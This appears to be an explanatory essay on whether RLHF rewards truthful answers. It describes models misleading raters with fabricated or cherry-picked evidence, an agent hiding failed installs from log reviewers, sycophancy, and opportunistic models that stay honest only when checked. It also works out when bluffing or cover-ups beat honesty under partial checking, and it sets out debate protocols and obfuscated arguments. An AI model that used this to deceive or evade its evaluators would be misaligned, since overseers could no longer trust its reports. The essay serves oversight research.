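# Whether truthful answers are the cheapest route to human approval

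## What the question is and the terms needed to follow it

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from human approval. People called raters read a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like those. Researchers disagree about whether this process favours true answers. A true answer may be the easiest way to win a rater's approval, since the evidence supports it, but a false one may do just as well if the rater can't tell that it's false.

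In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far too long to read carefully in the three minutes allowed. Raters had a reason to try, since they earned three dollars for a correct verdict and half that for a wrong one. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The correct answer was that this could improve the publications, but the model argued that publishers would end up with more money. It supported this with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence. The rater agreed with the model and cited the statistics as a reason.

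A model in this position can work through the passage and find the right answer, or it can write a plausible case for the wrong one. Either may win approval. Whether answering truthfully is "cheaper" depends on how training uses approval and on what the word means.

### From a rating to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It is no longer the only method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics with a known solution. The dispute about approval and truth matters most where a program can't check the answer.

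*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It began with a model that had already learned from example answers written by people. About 40 contractors then ranked new answers from the model from best to worst, with between four and nine answers for each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so a modest amount of reading produces a lot of data.

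Even so, training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Human ratings are slow, expensive and inconsistent, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. So OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number, $r$. Training sets these numbers so that the gap between two answers gives the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

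$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that a rater picks answer A over another answer depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 in A's favor means that the rater picks A about 88% of the time. A high score means that people would like the answer better than the alternatives, but no score is high enough to show that the answer is true.

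The last step changes the model that writes the answers, which researchers call the policy. The policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. In its basic form the procedure maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Correctness appears nowhere in the expression. It can affect the reward only through what the raters noticed and what the reward model learned from them.

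The question involves three distinct quantities. Correctness is whether an answer is right by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Approval is a rater's favourable judgment, based on what the rater can see at the time. Predicted approval is the reward model's score, which is the only feedback the policy receives in this procedure.

Approval differs from correctness partly because raters hurry and take shortcuts. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Another reason, which Lambert calls subtle but important, is that the answer a rater chooses is often just better than the others on the screen. If every answer is wrong, the rater still picks one, and the policy learns from it.

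Predicted approval can also differ from actual approval. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6% for other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects disagreement among people.

Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting faults in how the reward is assigned, without doing the task better. In an early case that Wen and colleagues cite, a summarising model trained on an automatic score learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well. Anyone who read one could see the failure. A model that exploits human raters' weaknesses is harder to catch, because the developers who inspect its answers have much the same weaknesses.

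Many development teams replace some or all human ratings with ratings from another AI model. A "judge" is the person or model whose ratings determine the reward.

### What "cheapest" can mean

Truthful answers could be the "cheapest" route to approval in the sense that they earn the most reward per answer, on average. Whether they do depends on how often the judge approves true answers, how often it approves false ones, and how much reward a false answer loses when the judge catches it. From these numbers, one can calculate the detection rate at which lying no longer earns more than telling the truth.

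But two behaviours can earn the same reward, and then something else determines which one the model learns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. To do its job, the system predicts what the camera will show, so it contains information about whether a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera. The owners train it to answer questions about the vault, using only situations that people can fully understand.

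Two different behaviours fit that training perfectly. The system could report what its internal model contains, or it could report what a person watching the video would conclude. The answers differ only when a thief has fooled the camera, and by design that never happens in training. "Cheapest" here means easiest for training to find. Christiano and colleagues ask which behaviour is simpler to encode, and the answer isn't obvious. Imitating a human viewer requires a model of how people reason, while honest reporting requires a translation from the system's concepts into human ones, which may become more complicated as the system's picture of the world grows. If the human raters make mistakes during training, training favours imitation, because a system that imitates the raters is rewarded for reproducing their mistakes.

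*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this as a theorem. If the feedback is perfect throughout training but the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside it, no training method that looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest model, because it may instead produce one that says what the evaluator would believe. The theorem doesn't show how often this would happen. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any model over others that perform equally well, whereas Christiano and colleagues were looking for a way to make training favour honest models.

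Answers also differ in how much work they take to produce. If the vault system has already worked out where the diamond is, saying so may take less computation than working out what a person would think. On a hard question that the model hasn't yet solved, finding the right answer tends to take more work than writing a few fluent sentences that are plausible but wrong. Christiano and colleagues considered comparing a model's answers across many situations, so that a false story would have to stay consistent across all of them. Answering honestly might then take the least work. They suspected that a dishonest model could learn to pass the consistency checks too, though they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

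A model might earn the most reward by telling the truth but never learn to do so, because it learned to bluff first. So a result about one sense of "cheapest" (reward, ease of learning or computation) doesn't carry over to the others. Experiments in which judges watch two models argue opposite sides mostly measure reward, since they show which answer the judges choose. Experiments that train a model on approval show the combined effect of reward and ease of learning. Computation comes up mainly in theoretical work.

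### Lies, errors and misleading selections

Friedl and colleagues call a model truthful if it says what is true and honest if it says what it believes, meaning the answer that its own picture of the world makes most probable. A model lies when it gives an answer that it represents as false. A model that gives its best guess without recognising that the guess is wrong is honest but not truthful.

This limits what any argument about incentives can show. A model that doesn't know the answer isn't withholding the truth to win approval. Reward can push it to find out, or to admit that it doesn't know, but can't make it report knowledge it lacks. When a model gives a false answer, it's hard to tell from outside whether it knew the true one. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because they had no way to read the model's beliefs. The open-access answer was wrong, but nothing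 in it shows whether the model represented it as wrong.

A model can also mislead using only true statements. Wen and colleagues found models defending wrong answers with fragments picked from the passage. Checking each fragment against the passage will confirm that it is there but won't reveal what the model left out, and a rater who hasn't read the whole passage is unlikely to notice the omission.

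### Whose approval it is

Paid annotators and ordinary users both supply approval, under different conditions. InstructGPT's contractors passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. But most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to guess what the person asking wanted. OpenAI's researchers set the contractors' priorities, putting helpfulness first in the training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

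Not all annotators get that much support. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation into the work of people who rated answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, and their guidelines sometimes told them they did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One training example asked them to judge dosage advice for a blood pressure drug.

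Users show whether they approve of an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers side by side. They know what they wanted, and some will eventually find out whether the answer worked. But they usually click before that, and they haven't been trained to look for mistakes. Some companies use these clicks only to compare models, not to train them, and according to Lambert the preference data behind the most popular models comes from professional workforces.

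Training a model on user ratings can quickly change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of reward, along with several other changes. In small trials, users seemed to like the new version. After release, it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company blamed the combination of changes, and said that user feedback probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

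### The argument and the replies to it

The argument against approval as a guide to truth is that if a judge's verdict sets the reward, training favours whatever convinces the judge. If the judge can't always tell true from false, a model free to say false things has more convincing answers to choose from than one that keeps to the truth.

One reply is based on partial checking, which means verifying only some claims or some answers. A lying model then risks exposure with every claim, while an honest model has no lies to hide or keep consistent. Another reply is based on experiments in which two models argue before a judge, where the more persuasive side tends to have the correct answer. A third is that errors come to light later, when bad code crashes or bad advice fails, and developers can then train against them.

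The answer matters because approval is much easier to measure than correctness. Establishing correctness often takes experts working without a time limit, so they can check only a small sample of what a model writes. If truthful answers are the easiest way to win approval, then users' approval of a model is some evidence that it is truthful. Suppose that a judge approves 80% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones (the judge's false positive rate). Approval then doubles the odds that an answer is right. Now suppose that further training makes the wrong answers more convincing, until the judge approves 80% of those too. The model's ratings have gone up, but approval no longer provides any information about correctness.

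## The argument from incentives, and what partial checking does to it

The argument from incentives is that training can be expected to make wrong answers more convincing. Its premises are that trial and error improves a model's persuasiveness more readily than its understanding, that raters make errors a capable model can predict, and that training leads the model to whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

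In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), defends the premise about persuasion with the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is not an option for someone helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it should widen the gap between how well we can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Christiano expected people to notice and fix bad measures for a while, until the systems grew too complex for human reasoning to keep up.

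The premise about predictable errors comes from Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay about an imaginary company that trains a powerful model, Alex, on human feedback across many tasks. When raters hold a false belief, Alex gets less reward for correcting it than for repeating it. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would have gotten more reward for lying about it. Raters also reward charm and visible effort, and they tend to overlook harms that are delayed or spread thinly across many people. A model that can do advanced research would have learned these tendencies.

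Cotra concludes from this that a model that is always honest never earns more reward than one that is honest except where it sees that dishonesty would earn more. The second model earns more if the training data contains even a few situations it can exploit, and the same if there are none.

In the diamond vault example of Christiano and colleagues, raters' mistakes likewise favour a system that imitates the raters. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) uses an everyday example to show that a single mistake is enough to favour such a system. A trainer marks a model's answers right or wrong, rejecting, for example, the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Suppose the trainer gets one of 1,000 marks wrong. The rule "say what is true" then fits 999 of the marks, while the rule "say what the questioner believes" fits all 1,000.

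Honesty may have an advantage beyond the reward it earns, because holding one set of beliefs while presenting another is complicated. Cold Takes' *Appendices* to Cotra's essay grant that this might be enough to favor honesty if it earned almost as much reward as the alternative. Cotra expected it to earn significantly less, so much depends on the size of the gap and whether developers can shrink it.

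### Raters who see only part of what happened

The argument works even if raters are careful and unbiased. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who reasons sensibly but sees only some of the evidence, such as a log of what an AI agent did. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then maximises how good the behaviour looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of how good it is, $J$.

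The two differ by the rater's errors. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overrates a policy's behaviour and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underrates it. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

If the policy that looks best is actually worse than some other policy, the rater must overrate it more than the other policy or underrate it less. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underrating "overjustification", because the policy gives up real value to make its work visible. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's results, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the best-looking policy is not the best one, it shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that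 what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

Deceptive inflation is defined by the rater's beliefs rather than the agent's statements, so an agent can meet the definition without saying anything false. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained the two conditions on the AXRP podcast (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, 2024): the rater overestimates how good the agent's behaviour is, and the agent benefits because its objective is the rater's good opinion.

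Lang and colleagues work through a case where an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a set of tools for running programs on graphics chips. Installing both is worth 11, and installing the driver and stopping is worth 1. If the agent tries CUDA and fails, the result is worth −4, or $-4-r$ if it also suppresses the error message, where $r$ is a penalty for hiding the failure. The rater reads only the log. A log that mentions the driver and nothing else could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater gives hiding a probability of $p_H$, that log looks worth

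$$1 - p_H(5 + r)$$

The rater scores an openly logged failure at −4, so hiding it scores higher whenever $p_H < 5/(5+r)$. With a penalty of $r = 1$, the threshold is about 83%. A rater who suspects a cover-up half the time still scores the quiet log at −2, which is better than −4. When Lang and colleagues simulated a rater with that much suspicion and an installation that worked half the time, standard RLHF produced an agent that suppressed its errors.

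A more suspicious rater stops the agent from hiding failures but can cause a different problem. If the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should install the driver and stop. But stopping leaves a quiet log, and a rater who is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure scores it at −4.4, lower than a visible failure. In the simulation, the agent learned to attempt the installation, which is worth −2.5 on average, instead of stopping, which is worth 1.

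Developers might try to correct for the blind spot by modelling what the rater can see and believe. In the simulations, this fixed three of the four cases. It failed when the agent hid errors from a half-suspicious rater. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to write down than a simulated rater's.

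The theorem describes what goes wrong when an agent's behavior looks better or worse than it is, but not how often this happens or how large the difference is. It also assumes the rater doesn't know the agent's habits. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would rate it correctly on average, even without seeing any logs.

### How much checking makes honesty pay

With partial checking, developers can change the rewards by verifying some answers against evidence the rater didn't have and deducting reward when they find a falsehood. This may not be enough to remove the incentive to give false answers.

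Suppose that a model which honestly tries to answer a question gets it right with probability $q$. A right answer earns average approval $a_T$, and an honest attempt that fails earns $a_0$. The expected reward for honesty is

$$H = q\,a_T + (1-q)\,a_0$$

The model could instead write a convincing falsehood. This earns $a_F$ unless a check catches it, which happens with probability $c$, and then the model loses $L$. The expected reward is

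$$(1-c)\,a_F - c\,L$$

Setting the two equal gives the detection rate above which falsehood stops paying:

$$c^* = \frac{a_F - H}{a_F + L}$$

As an illustration, suppose a hard question has $q = 0.4$, with $a_T = 0.8$, $a_0 = 0.1$ and $a_F = 0.7$. Honesty then gets an average approval of 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, while an unchecked falsehood gets 0.7. If a caught falsehood gets zero approval ($L = 0$), checks have to catch about 46% of falsehoods before honesty does better. If a caught falsehood loses a full point ($L = 1$), catching 19% is enough. On an easy question with $q = 0.9$ and the same approval values, honesty gets 0.73, which is more than falsehood gets even without checks.

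| Chance that an honest attempt is right | Reward for honesty | Detection rate needed if L = 0 | If L = 1 | If L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 76% | 31% | 9% |
| 40% | 0.38 | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.73 | none | none | none |

A large penalty can thus make up for infrequent checks, which is the best thing about the reply, since checking is expensive and penalties cost almost nothing to impose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, prove a more general version. In their set-up a second model, the monitor, reads the full record of what an agent did and reports any deception it finds. A verifier then tests the monitor's report and turns confirmed accusations into penalties. (An opponent in a debate does a similar job to the monitor.) If the verifier is perfect, and some honest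 policy does the task as well as any other, the agent and monitor settle on honest behaviour as long as every deceptive policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected confirmed penalty}) > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the amount by which a policy looks better than it is, $\pi^*$ is the honest policy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is what the deceptive policy gains from the evaluator's mistakes. Like the simple calculation, the inequality requires the expected punishment to exceed the gain from deceiving.

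### Truthful on easy questions, convincing on hard ones

A model can use different approaches for different questions. Suppose that checks catch 10% of falsehoods and that the model loses a point for each one caught. A convincing falsehood then earns 0.53 on any question, while the reward for honesty rises with the chance of being right. The two are equal when that chance is about 61%. The model gets the most approval by answering truthfully above that level and bluffing below it.

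Suppose half the questions are easy ones that the model would get right 90% of the time, and half are hard ones that it would get right 40% of the time. A model that is always honest then averages about 0.56, one that always bluffs averages 0.53, and one that bluffs only on the hard questions averages 0.63. The last model is the opportunist that Cotra describes. It would be difficult to recognise from its record because it gives true answers to the questions that people can most easily verify, and it would score well on a test of truthfulness built from such questions.

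Current systems show some sign of this pattern. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, to succeed at difficult tasks, models sometimes take steps nobody intended, such as using access keys they shouldn't or deleting files. The post speculates that a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success causes this and related behaviour. That fits the calculation, although other causes could produce the same behaviour.

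More checking shrinks the range of questions on which bluffing gets more approval, on average, than an honest attempt. If checks catch 20% of falsehoods, bluffing does better only when the model has less than a 37% chance of being right. At 30% detection, that threshold falls to 13%. Above about 35% detection, an honest attempt does better even if it is certain to fail.

At that point honest answers earn more reward than lies on every question. But an opportunistic model, which lies only when lying would earn more reward, would also answer honestly throughout training and earn the same reward as an honest model. The reply from partial checking is therefore compatible with Cotra's argument. Checking can make honesty the best behaviour in training, but it can't by itself ensure that the model would stay honest if the checks stopped.

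### What the checks have to be like

The calculation uses the same value of $c$ for every falsehood, but in practice $c$ depends on what the model can predict and what the checker can understand.

If the model can predict which answers the developers will check, it can be honest on those and bluff on the others. Suppose they check one answer in five and catch every falsehood in the answers they check. With a one-point penalty and unpredictable checks, bluffing on a hard question earns an average of 0.36, slightly less than the 0.38 for honesty. A model that can predict the checks averages 0.64, even though the developers check just as many answers.

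Developers can make checks unpredictable by planting apparent chances to cheat in the training data and penalising the model for taking them. Cold Takes accepts that this would discourage some bad behaviour, since any opportunity might be a trap. But a model that finds a security flaw using knowledge no human has could confidently infer that nobody had planted it. This would happen more often as the model got better at research.

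Checkers must also recognise the falsehoods in the answers they check. The detection rate is the share of answers checked multiplied by the chance that the checker spots a falsehood. Checking half of all answers with a checker who spots 30% of falsehoods gives a rate of 15%, which is too low for the hard question. The average rate can also be misleading, because a model can drift during training toward the falsehoods that checkers miss. If checks catch 40% of falsehoods in general but only 10% of one kind, falsehoods of that kind still earn 0.53.

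Better checkers help, up to a point. Cold Takes describes a scheme in which sixth-graders rate the answers Alex gives to third-graders, ninth-graders rate the answers it gives to sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to always expect a better-informed judge. But the scheme can't go beyond the best judges available, and a capable model could write to please them. In the example of the medieval Church, having its best scholars judge the answers would not have made it any safer to report the truth about the Sun. Asking the model to justify its answers works well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to give and decisive, but in policy or economics a persuasive justification can support a wrong conclusion.

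Checkers can sometimes know the truth in another way. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault, deliberately try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A system that imitated the watchers would get those cases wrong and lose reward. But they objected that the system could learn to imitate a more thorough watcher, one who considers every trick a human operator might think of. It would then pass all the checks and still be wrong about tricks that no human would think of. Known answers therefore raise the detection rate, but only for falsehoods that someone on the checking side can understand.

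Li and colleagues prove that some verifier error is tolerable. Their monitor earns a fixed reward for a correct accusation, earns nothing for correctly reporting that all is well, and loses the same amount for a false accusation or a missed deception. If the verifier's average error is less than half that amount in every case, a false accusation cannot score better than a correct all-clear, and the monitor still does best by telling the truth. The penalties must also be large enough, after allowing for the error, to outweigh what deception gains. Because the limit on error applies even to the worst case, a single kind of deception that the verifier consistently fails to confirm is enough to violate it, and training would tend to find that kind.

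Finally, the checks mustn't penalise honest mistakes too heavily. The simple calculation penalises only deliberate falsehoods, but a checker often can't tell a lie from a mistake. If the one-point penalty applies to every wrong answer the checks catch, an honest attempt at the hard question also becomes riskier, and the detection rate needed rises from 19% to about 31%. False alarms have a similar effect. If checks catch a quarter of all falsehoods but also wrongly penalise 10% of honest answers, honesty earns 0.24 on the hard question, compared with 0.28 for falsehood.

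The danger is greatest when the model has tried a question and detected that it failed. It can admit the failure, which earns $a_0$, or cover it up. With $a_0 = 0.1$ and a one-point penalty, covering up scores better on average unless checks catch at least 35% of cover-ups. This threshold doesn't depend on how easy the question was, so even the model that does best by honestly attempting easy questions has an incentive to bluff when an attempt fails. If admitting failure loses half a point instead of earning a tenth, the threshold rises to 71%. The agent in the CUDA example had the same incentive, since an openly logged failure scored worse than a log that didn't mention it.

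One remedy is to increase the reward for admitting failure. Raising $a_0$ to 0.4 lowers the detection rate needed to deter a cover-up to about 18%, and OpenAI's method of rewarding models for confessing rests on a related inequality. However, a model that is rewarded nearly as much for admitting failure as for succeeding has less incentive to try.

### Using the rater's own uncertainty

All of these checks need someone who can establish the truth. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested using the rater's own probabilities to narrow the gap without such a person. If the rater favours one answer with 80% confidence on each of 100 unrelated questions, and that confidence is well calibrated, about 20 of the favourites are wrong. A reward that rises with the probability the rater gives to each answer would teach the model to pick the favourite every time. But by the rater's own estimate, the chance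 that all 100 favourites are right is about two in ten billion.

The suggestion was to penalise any set of answers with a simple property that the rater's beliefs make extremely unlikely, such as agreeing with the rater far too often. A model that always agreed would lose reward, while a truthful one would very rarely be penalised. This removes the advantage of flattery but doesn't favour truthful answers in particular. A model that disagreed on 20 questions chosen at random would do as well as a truthful one, because the rater's beliefs provide no way to distinguish its answers from the true ones.

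The proposal also depends on raters' confidence matching their accuracy, and the reader who made it conceded that this isn't true of real raters. Another option was to train only on questions where raters are nearly certain, but the model would then get no practice on the rest. In her reply, Cotra thought that choosing easy questions, giving raters AI assistance, using debate and checking different versions of a model for consistency would all narrow the gap. She still expected that sometimes-dishonest policies would probably keep some advantage.

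## Mathematical models of debate: when the true answer wins

Checking works only if someone can recognise a falsehood, and debate gives that job to a second model. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate*. Their proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question, but mathematical models can show for which questions, debaters and judges it would hold.

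### A long argument and one checked step

Suppose a judge has to decide what eight invoices add up to but has time to open only one. The amounts are 12, 7, 9, 4, 15, 6, 8 and 10, so the correct total is 71. One model, Alice, claims that it is 81. The rules require her to split her total in two, so she claims 32 for the first four invoices and 49 for the last four. The last four add up to 39, so her opponent, Bob, points to them. Alice splits the 49 into 21 and 28, and Bob points to the 28. She splits that into 8 and 20, and Bob points to the 20. The judge opens the last invoice and finds that it is for 10.

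Alice could have put her error somewhere else, but she couldn't get rid of it, because if a total is wrong and its two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too. The judge does three small additions and opens one invoice. A million invoices would take only 20 splits. If Alice had claimed the correct total, 71, Bob would have had no error to point to.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a huge number, with the judge testing a single number at the end. They also give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections and leaves out everything else, such as the beaches and the weather. If both sides always make their best objection,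 the result of that one line is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Similarly, a spectator of the board game Go who can only count the score can learn from one game which of two experts is probably stronger.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, gives an idea of how far this could go. Let $H$ be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question $q$. With one adviser, the judge can settle any question where the adviser can supply a solution $x$ that passes the check. An opponent adds another layer:

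$$\exists x\; \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Alice wins if she has a statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Each further turn adds a layer to this condition. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough turns, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time. They call the result an analogy because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

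### Interested parties and sceptical listeners

Economists had already studied a similar problem. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when someone can make a good decision using only information from people who want to influence that decision. In their model, the listener can verify whatever the parties say, so the parties don't lie, but they can be vague or leave things out.

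One interested party may be enough to reveal the truth if the listener is sceptical. Suppose a seller knows that a car's condition is 7 out of 10, and can prove any true statement such as "at least 5" or "at least 6". A sceptical buyer takes "at least 6" to mean exactly 6, because a seller with a better car would have said so. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. But the buyer has to know what the seller wants and what the seller could have proved.

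Competition can make up for a less sophisticated listener if the parties' interests conflict strongly enough, because whenever the listener is about to make the wrong decision, one of the parties gains by revealing the fact that would correct it. Debate creates this conflict by allowing only one side to win. But it doesn't ensure that the judge can verify the debaters' statements, or that the debaters have time to make all the statements that matter.

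### How many rounds the truth needs

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debate when time is short. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing facts, one each per round, for $N$ rounds. The model leaves out outright lies because the opponent would point them out and the judge can verify any single fact. At the end, the judge estimates the answer from the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

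Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if only the correct answer can win when both sides play as well as possible. More generally, if $f$ is the correct answer and $a$ is the winning one, a debate is $\epsilon$-truth-promoting if optimal play always gives

$$|a - f| \leq \epsilon$$

If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, then $N$ rounds are enough to make the debate truth-promoting. Each debater has $N$ turns, so either one can reveal every relevant fact, whatever the opponent does. The judge's estimate is then correct.

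With fewer rounds, the error can be very large. Suppose the question is whether a contract meets all ten of a regulator's conditions, and it does. The judge starts by treating each condition as equally likely to hold or fail. In a five-round debate, an honest debater can show that five conditions hold, while the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant facts. The judge's estimate that all ten hold is then

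$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 3\%$$

The correct answer is 100%, but a debater has to say 3% to win. Nine rounds would raise the estimate to 50%, and ten would raise it to 100%.

A sceptical listener like the car buyer would do better than the judge in the model. The opponent could have won by naming any condition that failed, so the opponent's silence suggests that all ten hold. The judge ignores this and treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them.

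Scepticism is less useful when the question is whether an odd or even number of conditions hold. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until the judge learns the last relevant fact. No single fact refutes either side, so a debater's silence reveals little. In a nine-round debate about ten conditions, a debater who answers "50%" and mentions none of the conditions can beat one who gives the correct answer.

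A short debate can also favour the side with a few strong arguments over the side with more evidence overall. When facts are independent pieces of evidence, each one shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Suppose one side has three pieces of evidence worth 2 each, and the other has twenty worth 0.5 each. All the evidence adds up to 6 − 10 = −4, which makes the first side's claim about 2% likely. But if each side presents one piece per round, the total after three rounds is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, and the judge thinks the claim is 99% likely. The first side stays ahead through round eleven.

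Debaters can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the other side several turns to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could refute Alice's total because he could add up the invoices himself. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when the honest debater can't check the answer this way. The dishonest debater makes an argument out of many plausible steps, at least one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Such arguments had emerged in earlier empirical work on debate.

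*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the factors, and no known method can find them efficiently. Alice divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval but not which, so he has to guess. She then divides the interval he picked into ten smaller ones.

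If one claim in ten is false at each of three levels, Bob has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing his way to the flaw. In the earlier calculation for a hard question, an honest attempt earned 0.38 points and an undetected falsehood earned 0.7. At that detection rate, a caught falsehood would have to lose about 320 points for an honest attempt to earn more on average.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says her argument has a hidden flaw, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If the number were prime, Alice would divide the range the same way and make the same claims. Lying is easier here than refuting the lie, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues hoped.

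### Rules that limit hidden flaws

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that Bob can then point to a bad step and the judge needs to check only that one. The honest side does little more work than going through the argument once, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Alice's trick with the intervals no longer works, because she would have to list impossibly many divisions. But an honest debater also can't defend a true answer if its full justification is too long to write.

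Raters often disagree about a step, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. If $K$ measures how strongly these errors can affect the conclusion, the number of ratings needed grows with $K^2$. The method therefore saves little work when the conclusion is sensitive to small errors throughout the argument.

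The judge may not have to read much. In a protocol from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. If the computation consists of $s$ simple logical steps, each with two inputs, the judge reads at most

$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. These are Bob's pointer, the result Alice gave for that step and the two inputs to it. A computation of a million steps requires about 23 bits. More generally, any problem that debate can settle efficiently requires a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. However, this result gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. It shows that the judge's reading time needn't be an obstacle, but not how a realistic Bob would find a hidden flaw.

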